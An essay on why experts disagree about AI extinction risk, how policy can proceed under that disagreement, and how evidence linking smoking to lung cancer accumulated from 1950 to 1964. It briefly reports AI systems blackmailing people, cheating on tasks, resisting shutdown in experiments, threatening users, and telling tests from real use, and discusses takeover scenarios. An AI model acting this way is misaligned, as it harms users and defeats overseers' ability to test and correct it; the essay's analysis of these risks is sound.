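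A lack of evidence can still be informative if a real danger would probably have produced some by now. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of a danger at 10%, and thinks that if it were real there would be a 50% chance of clear signs already. If no signs have appeared, the estimate should fall to about 5%. If the chance of seeing signs this early was only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

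El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, thinks the reduction should be substantial. He notes that the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and that sixty years had passed without one. But for most of those years no computer could have started one, so its absence is very weak evidence against a future one. El Louadi also reported that nobody had observed AI systems strategically working against their makers' intentions, but the United Nations panel has since recorded shutdown experiments that count against this claim.

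In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expect a theory about how training shapes AI to make falsifiable predictions about current systems. This is more reasonable than expecting Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. Barnett and his colleagues run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point to cases of AI systems blackmailing people and cheating on tasks. Barnett and his colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks more like human misconduct than the alien motives the theory describes.

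The two sides also disagree about how much warning there will be. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems are in a position like Microsoft's, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. If they are right, AI systems will cause serious but survivable failures first, and researchers will be able to count them, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the absence of such failures is no reason to feel safe.

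### What should happen to the estimates

If experts disagree about AI risk because evidence is missing, argument alone shouldn't bring them to agreement. The 2022 tournament fits this prediction, since few participants changed their minds despite months of discussion and cash rewards for persuading others. On this view, experts' estimates should stay scattered until researchers have something relevant to measure, and then rise or fall with the measurements. People who think AI is in the early phase of a real hazard expect the estimates to rise.

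But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If that is the main cause, experts may see the same new measurements and still disagree. Some of the disagreement may also come from differing assumptions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, and clearer questions would reduce that part without new data.

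The estimates could also converge without better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters may start from the medians of earlier surveys and adjust them only slightly. A narrower range would therefore support this view only if the forecasters could point to the measurements that changed their minds.

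## The view that expert agreement is the wrong test

Some critics think outsiders would learn little even if AI researchers' estimates converged. They argue that knowing how to build AI gives researchers no special ability to foresee how it will affect the world. A separate argument is that governments can justify a decision about a danger while experts still disagree about it.

### Why ask AI researchers?

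*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) objects that the 2023 AI Impacts survey treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. The team, who study science and technology at University College London, also think that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. In their own survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only about 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing about AI most worried them.

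Karnofsky doubts that any profession has the expertise for such forecasts, which supports the objection. An estimate of extinction risk depends partly on what governments will regulate and how people will react to early accidents, and a political scientist might know more about both than an AI researcher.

O'Donovan and colleagues also draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They think their results support this because researchers named a wide range of worries. This is weak support, since people can worry about different things and each be quite certain.

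This objection is a good reason not to treat the survey's 5% median as a measurement. It applies equally to the reassuring answers, because a researcher who says 0% also claims to know the future. The 1964 finding on smoking is much less open to the objection because it was not a forecast.

O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. But this is sensible only if the future risks are small or can wait, and a survey of researchers' worries can't show either.

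### Choosing a policy while experts disagree

People often take precautions against things they think probably won't happen. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a danger is real. If the probability that the danger is real is p, the precaution prevents an average loss of p × L. It is worth paying for when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

Three hypothetical experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 0.1%, 5% and 37%. The disaster would cost $1 trillion, and any one of four precautions would prevent it completely. The table shows which precautions each expert would support.

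| Cost of precaution (C) | C/L | Expert at 0.1% | Expert at 5% | Expert at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $200 billion | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| $500 billion | 50% | No | No | No |

All three experts agree on whether to take the precaution if C/L is below 0.1% or above 37%. If it is between 0.1% and 5%, only the most sceptical expert rejects the precaution. If it is between 5% and 37%, only the most worried expert supports it.

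The highest estimate is 370 times the lowest, but this gap makes no difference for the cheapest and the most expensive precautions. Whether a government needs experts to agree therefore depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report serious accidents costs little, so even sceptics might support it. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost far more, and experts probably wouldn't agree about it until their estimates were much closer.

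### Where the calculation breaks down

A precaution may not work. If the $10 billion precaution removes only a tenth of the danger, the probability needed to justify it rises from 1% to 10%, and the expert who estimates 5% would no longer support it.

A policy meant to reduce AI risk may also do harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. If thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees have the access needed for some safety research. If nonproliferation would make a catastrophe more likely, it wouldn't be worth adopting even if it were free. Two experts who assign the same probability to a catastrophe could therefore support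 opposite policies.

C is hard to estimate because it includes lost benefits, such as medicines that AI would have helped to find sooner. People who expect AI to become very powerful may think both the danger and the lost benefits are large, so a higher p doesn't always mean more support for precaution.

L is even harder to estimate when the danger is extinction. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and the expert who put the chance at 0.1% should be willing to spend $80 trillion to remove the danger. That is more than half of what the world produces in a year. Someone who put the chance at one in a million should still be willing to spend $80 billion. Some people would also count everyone who might have lived in the future, which makes L larger still. When L is this large, the formula justifies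 almost any precaution that works, so it is little help in choosing between them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. They distrust the probabilities, and they think the calculation leaves out the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Nobody knows how much weight to give a violation of that principle.

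These objections are strong against calculating the best policy from a single p(doom), but weaker against using the formula to check whether the disagreement matters. A government with reasonable estimates of C and L can see that the $500 million precaution is worth buying whether the chance is 0.1% or 37%, even if it has no idea which is right.

### Waiting for better evidence

The formula also compares only acting now with never acting, although governments can often wait and learn more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

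Bengio and colleagues report that testing AI models before release has become harder. The models more often distinguish between a test and real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

Casper and colleagues argue that if governments demand too much evidence before they regulate, they may never get it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong, so outside researchers could not learn which of its decisions led to the behaviour. A law requiring such reports would help, but a legislature that insisted on seeing the evidence before regulating would never pass it.

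Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce information. This proposal is the most persuasive part of the case for acting early, because such rules cost little and could help experts agree. Restricting what companies may build needs more support, because restrictions cost more and a mistake is harder to undo.

### How much risk people will accept

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, they would still have to decide how much risk was worth taking. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, put this question to 111 US national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had worked in government, for a median of ten years.

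Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, a much smaller disaster than the loss of 10% of humanity used in the forecasting surveys. They also gave the highest probability of catastrophe that society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. The second answer is in effect an estimate of C/L, where the precaution is giving up that lead.

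About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, while 12% set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Some of these professionals would tolerate at least twenty times as much risk as others, and that disagreement would remain even if all AI researchers agreed on p.

The most widely noticed result was that 61% thought the danger was at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, gives this figure without saying that it covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, fewer than a third of the full sample. Respondents chose from ranges, and about nine of the 34 put the danger and their limit in the same range, so some of those nine may think the danger is slightly below their limit.

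The sample may also lean towards people who were already worried. The team recruited through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and acknowledges that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The 61% is therefore poor evidence of what national security professionals in general think.

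*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of harm to human life either, and that setting one calls for democratic deliberation. AI researchers can help estimate the probability of harm, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide how many lives a country should risk for economic or military advantage.

### Policies that help whoever is right

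In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts are unlikely to reach consensus about AI risk because their worldviews differ in ways that evidence probably can't resolve. They advise governments to choose policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions about AI turned out to be wrong.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this into a programme of institutional reform and resilience. They define resilience as society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit the pace of its effects. In their view, existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. For example, if AI speeds up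 drug discovery, patients will still have to wait for slow clinical trials, so they ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives examples of resilience. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help stop a terrorist whether or not AI had designed the pathogen. Hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding flaws in their software before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for restrictions that governments impose before anyone has demonstrated harm, especially when a less restrictive measure would work.

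They admit that governments have invested little in resilience so far. Building resilience requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order.

Resilience is a good answer to disasters from which society can recover, but extinction isn't one of them. The expert at 37% might welcome DNA screening and still think it does little about an AI system that nobody can switch off. Some forms of resilience could make that danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making advanced models widely available so that defenders can use them, but they concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend such measures cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. A government deciding on these measures has to judge which experts are more likely to be right.

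### When governments acted on asbestos and cigarettes

Governments sometimes acted on asbestos and tobacco before experts had agreed about all the dangers, and sometimes long afterwards.

| Year | Measure | What experts had agreed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Britain makes rules to control dust in asbestos factories | Asbestos dust scars the lungs |
| 1965 | US Congress requires a warning on cigarette packets | Smoking causes lung cancer |
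| 1985 | Britain bans blue and brown asbestos | Asbestos causes lung scarring and cancer |
| 1999 | Britain bans white asbestos | The same, with some dispute about how dangerous white asbestos is |
| 2005 | A ban takes effect across the European Union | The same |
| 2024 | The US issues a ban on the remaining uses of white asbestos | The same |

The British rules of 1931, which came a year after a government inquiry into the lungs of asbestos workers, required factories to draw dust away from the workers. Strong evidence that asbestos caused lung cancer did not appear until 1955, and the link to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, followed in 1960. By controlling dust to prevent one disease, Britain partly protected some workers against two others. But the rules largely left out people who handled asbestos in shipyards and on building sites.

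British officials acted on asbestos before anyone had established that it caused cancer, but doctors had already examined workers with damaged lungs. The case is therefore only a partial precedent for acting on AI before experts agree.

Insurers acted on less evidence. By 1918 American and Canadian life insurance companies were generally refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that the work was unhealthy. If they were wrong, they would lose only some premiums, so they could act on a suspicion. A factory owner who installed ventilation had to spend much more, and most of the benefit went to the workers.

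The American cigarette law passed in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's committee reported and eight years after the Public Health Service's 1957 statement on smoking. From 1966, packets carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". This warning was weaker than the committee's conclusion, and the law stopped states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on the packet. Printing a warning costs almost nothing, so the formula would have justified one well before 1964. But cigarette companies would have counted lost sales as a cost, even though those lost sales were part of the benefit to smokers who quit because of the warning.

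Asbestos bans took much longer. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban two years later. The judges accepted that asbestos could cause cancer, but ruled that the agency had not shown that milder restrictions would be inadequate. They also objected to the cost. By the agency's own estimates, the ban would have cost $450 million to $800 million and saved either 148 or 202 lives over 13 years, depending on how it counted future lives. Experts had agreed for decades that asbestos was deadly, but the ban failed largely because of a dispute about its cost and the number of lives it would save.

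## How the evidence on smoking accumulated, 1950 to 1957

Whether divided AI researchers resemble the divided doctors of the 1950s depends partly on how much evidence the doctors had. Just after the Second World War, they knew that lung cancer deaths were rising steeply, but there were several competing explanations. By 1957 they had large studies of several kinds, which were hard to reconcile with the view that cigarettes were harmless.

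### A rise in deaths with several possible causes

Doctors in England and Wales attributed 612 deaths to lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Only a small part of the rise came from more people living to the ages at which cancer is common. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) quotes rates that allow for this, which rose among men from 1.1 deaths per 100,000 a year in 1901–20 to 10.6 in 1936–39. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, described a similar rise among white American men, from 3.8 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956.

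Some specialists thought that most or all of the increase in lung cancer was an illusion, because doctors had become better at recognising a disease they used to record as bronchitis or something else. Percy Stocks, who worked on Britain's death statistics, pointed out that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. If better diagnosis were the explanation, deaths should have risen fastest in those cities. Doll and Hill accepted that better diagnosis explained some of the increase but not all.

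In the 1920s people had suggested that the apparent increase was caused by pollution, tobacco, poison gas from the First World War or the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. By the late 1940s the main suspects were smoking and polluted air, including car exhaust, dust from tarred roads and smoke from coal fires. Cars and cigarettes had become common in the same decades, so nobody could tell from the timing alone which was to blame.

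German researchers had already compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other people. In 1939 Franz Müller reported that 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men of similar ages. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about five times as high among the patients. Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger published a second German study in 1943. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains that English-speaking scientists rarely cited either study until much later, partly because of the war. Doll and Hill did cite Müller, but thought studies as small as his could not settle the question.

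Kinlen (2005) recalls in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that Stocks and the cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway pressed for an investigation in Britain. Kennaway had already pointed to cigarettes, but his case rested on statistical correlations, which, according to *Medicine and the Public*, carried little weight at the time. The Medical Research Council, which funded British medical science, called a conference on lung cancer in February 1947, and Doll and Hill's study came out of it.

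The smoking debate before 1950 is more like the current debate on AI risk than the smoking debate after 1950 is, because experts disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and had few studies to consult. Unlike with AI, though, they already had thousands of deaths to explain.

### The case-control studies of 1950

Researchers published five case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer within nine months in 1950. The largest American study began after Ernst Wynder, a medical student, watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer and later learned from the man's widow that he had smoked two packs a day. Wynder had no training in statistics and had never heard of epidemiology, according to *When truth is unwelcome*, Michael Thun's history of these studies. Evarts Graham, a well-known chest surgeon and heavy smoker, doubted that the study was needed, but Wynder persuaded him to allow interviews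 with patients on the surgical wards.

Wynder and Graham collected 684 cases of lung cancer, and interviewers spoke to 634 of the patients in person. Among 605 men with the more common types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, defined as averaging less than one cigarette a day for twenty years. Among male patients without lung cancer, the age-adjusted figure was 14.6%. Just over half of the lung cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the others. The percentages of non-smokers imply an odds ratio of about 13, although Thun puts it at nearly 7.

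The design was so unfamiliar that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated to publish a smaller study by Morton Levin and his colleagues. When the journal received a paper with similar findings by Ernst Wynder and the famous surgeon Evarts Graham, it published both in the same issue.

Doll and Hill asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or large bowel. Four hospital social workers interviewed the patients about their smoking. For each lung cancer patient, they also interviewed a control, a patient in the same hospital who was of the same sex and five-year age group but did not have cancer. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker.

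The final comparison covered 709 lung cancer patients and 709 controls. The results for men were as follows.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 | 649 |

At first sight the groups look alike, because nearly every man in both had smoked. In percentages, 99.7% of the cancer patients and 95.8% of the controls were smokers. The difference is clearer in the odds. Among the cancer patients there were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers, or about 324 to 1. Among the controls there were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. The odds ratio is

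(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

Because lung cancer was rare, the odds ratio in Doll and Hill's study means that smokers had roughly 14 times the risk of non-smokers. Doll and Hill did not report the figure, because nobody had yet worked out how to calculate and interpret odds ratios from studies like theirs. Thun thinks it would have been too high for readers to dismiss as bias.

Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. If smoking had nothing to do with lung cancer, each of the 29 non-smokers would have been about equally likely to be in either group. A split at least as lopsided as 2 to 27 in that direction would then be about as likely as getting no more than two heads in 29 coin tosses, which happens less than once in a million attempts. The size of the ratio is much less certain, because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers. If there had been four, the ratio would have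 been 7.

Doll and Hill could also compare men who smoked different amounts. The odds ratios in this table come from their counts, with pipe tobacco converted into cigarettes.

| Daily smoking | Men with lung cancer | Controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1–4 cigarettes | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| 5–14 cigarettes | 250 | 293 | 12 |
| 15–24 cigarettes | 196 | 190 | 14 |
| 25 cigarettes or more | 168 | 84 | 27 |

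All of these ratios depend on the same two non-smokers, but the odds of having lung cancer rather than being a control still rose with the amount smoked among smokers alone. They were more than three times as high for the heaviest smokers as for the lightest.

Among women, 19 of the 60 cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 32 of the 60 controls. The odds ratio was about 2.5, much lower than the men's, although most of the women who smoked had smoked little.

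The five studies did not all find such strong associations. Robert Schrek and his colleagues found that 14.6% of 82 American lung cancer patients were non-smokers, against 23.9% of men with certain other cancers, which gives an odds ratio of less than 2. A reader in 1950 could reasonably have thought that smoking probably mattered but been unsure how much.

### What critics could fairly say

The obvious weakness of Doll and Hill's study was its reliance on memory. They asked people who were already ill about habits going back decades, and a patient with a bad cough might exaggerate how much he had smoked. *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), a British Medical Journal editorial in the same issue as their paper, called the interviews the most likely source of error but said there were no obvious further precautions they could have taken.

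Doll and Hill had tested whether illness led patients to overstate their smoking. Patients with other respiratory diseases also had coughs to explain, yet they reported smoking about as much as patients with diseases elsewhere in the body. For faulty memory to explain the whole difference between the cancer patients and the controls, 25 of 27 lifelong non-smokers with cancer would have had to tell the interviewer that they had smoked every day for at least a year.

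The almoners might have been biased too. They nearly always knew which patients had cancer and where it was, so they could have pressed the lung cancer patients harder. Doll and Hill were able to check this because the almoners had interviewed 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the almoners had been inflating the answers, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers as well. About 8% of them smoked 25 or more a day, compared with about 25% of the patients who really had the disease. Their habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

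Critics could also object that the controls were hospital patients, who are not typical of the public. If the controls smoked unusually little, the cancer patients would look like heavy smokers by comparison. Doll and Hill compared patients in five broad groups of disease and found no significant difference in smoking between them. Later research showed that smoking also causes heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease, so smoking was probably more common among hospital patients than among the public, and the study would have underestimated the risk.

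Smoke should do more harm if people inhale it, but 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the smokers among the controls. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill used a larger comparison group. They still found no sign that inhaling increased the risk, and they admitted that they could not explain this.

They also could not directly rule out a confounder that made people both smoke and develop cancer, and wrote only that they could not think of one. They still concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing the disease. Doll later said he was surprised by how reluctant most cancer researchers and doctors were to accept this. Many of those doctors smoked, and the editorial remarked that smokers and non-smokers might each suspect the other side of prejudice.

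The editorial was also right that experimental evidence was scarce, but it suggested a test. Cigarettes had become popular in Iceland only recently, and doctors there had found just 12 primary lung cancers in 1,939 autopsies. If cigarettes were the cause, the disease should become more common there over the next twenty years.

### Asking people before they fell ill

Researchers turned to cohort studies to avoid relying on memory. Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) explains that Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors, who were easy to follow because they were on a medical register. The study covered 40,701 doctors. The first results appeared in June 1954 and a fuller report in 1956. In the first four and a half years, 1,714 of the male doctors aged 35 or over died, 84 of them from lung cancer.

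The American study was larger. Mendes describes in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement* how Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society enlisted 22,000 volunteers in 1952 to recruit men aged 50 to 69 and ask about their smoking. The study ended up with about 188,000 men. Each volunteer tracked five to ten of them and reported any deaths, and Hammond and Horn then obtained the death certificates. They published results after 20 months, in August 1954, and again after 44 months, in 1958. By then 448 of the men had died of lung cancer.

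The death rates in this table come from Burney's review. The American figures include only cancers confirmed under a microscope and exclude adenocarcinoma, a type that seemed less closely linked to smoking.

| Men studied | Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| British doctors | Non-smokers | 7 |
| | Light smokers | 47 |
| | Moderate smokers | 86 |
| | Heavy smokers | 166 |
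| American men | Never smoked | 3.4 |
| | Less than half a pack a day | 51.4 |
| | Half a pack to one pack | 59.3 |
| | One to two packs | 143.9 |
| | More than two packs | 217.3 |

In both countries the death rate rose with every step up in smoking. The heaviest American smokers died of these cancers at 64 times the rate of men who had never smoked, but that comparison is based on only four deaths among the men who had never smoked. When all lung cancer deaths are included, the rate was 127.2 for men who smoked only cigarettes and 12.8 for men who had never smoked, or about ten to one. This ratio is more dependable because it is based on 15 deaths among the men who had never smoked.

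Among the doctors, heavy smokers had about 24 times the risk of non-smokers. In 1950 Doll and Hill had guessed that the risk was about 50 times as high for people over 45, while stressing that this was speculative. Either the interviews or their assumptions about how much Londoners smoked had probably led them to overestimate the risk, but they had been right that it was large and grew with the amount smoked.

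Nearly all of these men answered questions about their smoking before anyone knew they had lung cancer, so the disease could not have distorted their answers. The researchers also didn't have to choose a separate control group, because the non-smokers came from the same population as the smokers. The main complaints about the 1950 studies therefore no longer applied.

Other objections still applied. Doctors are not typical of the public, and the American volunteers did not recruit men at random. More seriously, nobody had assigned these men to smoke, so a confounder such as inherited constitution could still be responsible, as the statisticians Joseph Berkson and R. A. Fisher would argue. The rates among men who had quit were some evidence against this. Among Hammond and Horn's men who had smoked less than a pack a day, the rate was 57.6 for those who still smoked and 8.3 for those who had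 stopped at least ten years earlier. If inherited constitution were the whole explanation, stopping should have made no difference, unless the men who stopped were also unusual.

Air pollution, a simpler alternative explanation, also fit the evidence poorly. City dwellers died of lung cancer more often than country people, and Burney thought pollution probably contributed. But in every controlled study he reviewed, non-smokers had less lung cancer than smokers in both the city and the country, so pollution could not explain the difference between them.

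### Mice and airways

To deal with other differences between smokers and non-smokers, researchers needed to decide who was exposed to tobacco, which they could do with mice but not with people. Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger collected tar with a machine that smoked cigarettes, mixed the tar with acetone and painted it on the backs of mice three times a week. Earlier experimenters had also produced tumours with tobacco tar, but critics had objected that they burned the tobacco at unrealistic temperatures. Graham designed the machine to imitate the way people smoke.

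The team reported its results in 1953. In one experiment with 81 mice, 59% developed papillomas (benign growths) and 44.4% developed skin cancer, according to the Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout*. Thun adds that treatment lasted 71 weeks on average, which may help explain why some shorter experiments had produced few tumours.

Graham told reporters that the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke could produce cancer. According to *Medicine*, a November 1953 news report in Time, researchers before the experiments had been careful to speak only of a correlation between smoking and lung cancer, because nobody had identified anything in tobacco smoke that caused the disease.

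The mice had concentrated tar on their skin, though, while smokers have diluted smoke in their lungs. The experiment showed that cigarette tar can cause cancer in a living animal, but not that smoking causes cancer in people, or how often. Attempts to produce lung tumours in animals with smoke itself had little success. The British researcher R. D. Passey spent five years exposing mice, rats and hamsters to strong cigarette smoke without producing a single lung tumour, and called this "a striking negative result".

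Painting mice could also support the rival explanation, air pollution, so someone who relied on mice alone could easily have blamed the wrong cause. Parascandola (2020), in *The other Surgeon General's report*, describes how the pathologist Paul Kotin found support for it by painting mice with extracts of Los Angeles air. In 1954 Kotin said that polluted air might be up to 20,000 times more potent as a cause of cancer than cigarette smoke. Doll and Hill had once reasoned in a similar way. They began their study expecting to blame road tar and car exhaust, partly because the products of burning coal caused more cancer on mouse skin than tobacco did.

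Pathologists looked for damage in the lungs of smokers. In 1957 Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues reported on about 25,000 slices of airway tissue from 117 people who had died. They looked for abnormal cells that might come before a tumour and for very early cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The 16 non-smokers had the fewest abnormalities. The 20 people who had smoked less than a pack a day had more, and the 47 who had smoked more than a pack had more again. The 34 who had died of lung cancer, all of them smokers, had the most.

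If smoking causes cancer gradually, smokers who die of other causes should have precancerous changes in their airways, and Auerbach's team found such changes. But the study again compared people who had chosen to smoke with people who had not, so a hidden difference between the two groups could in principle explain this result too.

Other researchers studied the steps between smoking and cancer. In 1955 chemists found that cigarette smoke contains benzpyrene, one of the substances in soot that scientists blamed for scrotal cancer in chimney sweeps. A. C. Hilding worked with the airways of freshly killed calves, which are lined with tiny moving hairs that sweep mucus and dirt out of the lungs. Smoke particles collected where he had damaged the hairs. This suggested how tar might stay in contact with the same cells for a long time, although Burney pointed out that nobody had yet followed the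 whole process in a human being.

### Why the combination was persuasive

By 1957 a critic could find a serious fault in each kind of study, but it was a different fault each time.

| Method | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control studies | Lung cancer patients had smoked more than other patients | Patients might misremember, and the controls might be untypical |
| Cohort studies | Smokers went on to die of lung cancer far more often | Smokers might differ from non-smokers in other ways |
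| Painting mice with tar | Cigarette tar caused cancer | Mouse skin is not a human lung |
| Autopsies | Smokers' airways had more abnormal cells | Abnormal cells are not yet cancer, and smokers might differ in other ways |

Doll and Hill's 1950 study relied on patients' memories of how much they had smoked, which could have been faulty. Their 1956 study avoided this problem because it recorded doctors' smoking habits before any lung cancer was diagnosed. Neither misreporting nor an inherited tendency to smoke could explain the tumors that tobacco tar caused in mice. A critic who still believed that cigarettes were harmless had to assume that several separate errors all happened to point the same way.

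Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose each of the four methods had a one in five chance of wrongly making cigarettes look dangerous. If the errors were unrelated, the chance that all four were wrong would be 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 625. But a hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers could spoil all three kinds of human study at once. If that were the only way they could go wrong, the three would count as one piece of evidence, and the chance that both they and the mouse experiment were misleading would be 1 in 25. The mouse experiment was a poor guide to the size of the risk, but it mattered because hidden differences between smokers and non-smokers could not affect it.

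The size of the effect was also evidence against a hidden factor. A hidden factor strong enough to produce a tenfold difference in death rates would have to be much more common among smokers than among non-smokers, and it should have been possible to find.

Several of the researchers were smokers or had at first doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Doll and Hill both smoked and had expected to find that roads were the cause. Graham, who had doubted that Wynder's study was worth doing, gave up smoking in 1951 according to Thun, or in 1952 according to The ASCO Post's *Paving the Way for the Surgeon General's Report*. He died of lung cancer in 1957. Hammond and Horn had been heavy cigarette smokers, but both had switched to pipes by June 1954, when they presented their first results to the American Medical Association. They later concluded that pipes also caused cancer. Time's report mentions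 Danish cancer experts who had scoffed at the link until they collected more data.

These researchers' changes of mind are better evidence than the opinions of people who had always disliked smoking, because the researchers had reasons to want the opposite answer and were persuaded by results that anyone could check. It is harder to learn in this way from researchers who become more worried about AI, unless they can say which results persuaded them.

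Many people were still unconvinced. In January 1955 Leonard Scheele, Burney's predecessor as Surgeon General, said that the evidence against cigarettes was insufficient because air pollution and other factors might be involved. Wilhelm Hueper, who ran research on environmental causes of cancer at the National Cancer Institute, wrote a monograph arguing that industrial exposures explained the rise in lung cancer better than cigarettes did. Hammond and Horn wrote in 1954 that in their opinion smoking caused lung cancer, but in 1957 the president of their own organisation, the American Cancer Society, opened a conference on lung cancer by asking the scientists to avoid discussing "proof" about cigarettes "like the plague".

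## How objections were answered and official bodies agreed, 1957 to 1964

By 1957 few critics denied that the smokers in the published studies had more lung cancer than the non-smokers, but they disputed the reason. The best-known dissenters were R. A. Fisher, who had invented many of the methods scientists use to design experiments; Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation; and Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute. Fisher suspected genes, Berkson suspected flaws in the studies or some general difference in health between smokers and non-smokers, and Hueper suspected industrial carcinogens.

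### Fisher's hidden gene

Fisher thought the early studies had made a good case for further investigation, but he complained that researchers were now making confident announcements instead. In letters reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he gave two reasons why smoking and lung cancer could go together even if smoking did not cause the cancer. The early stages of the disease might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

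Fisher had evidence for part of the genetic theory. If genes influence smoking, one-egg twins, who have the same genes, should have more similar habits than two-egg twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings. Among German men, smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 one-egg pairs (24%) and in 16 of 31 two-egg pairs (52%). A critic suggested that one-egg twins had similar habits because they copied each other. Fisher then obtained British data, mostly on women, that included 27 one-egg pairs separated at birth or soon after. Only 4 of those pairs had different habits, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together, so copying was an unlikely explanation.

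The twin data supported only half of Fisher's theory. He still had to show that the genes that encourage smoking also cause lung cancer, and he had only indirect evidence for this. For example, strains of mice differ in the cancers they develop, and people with blood group A get more stomach cancer.

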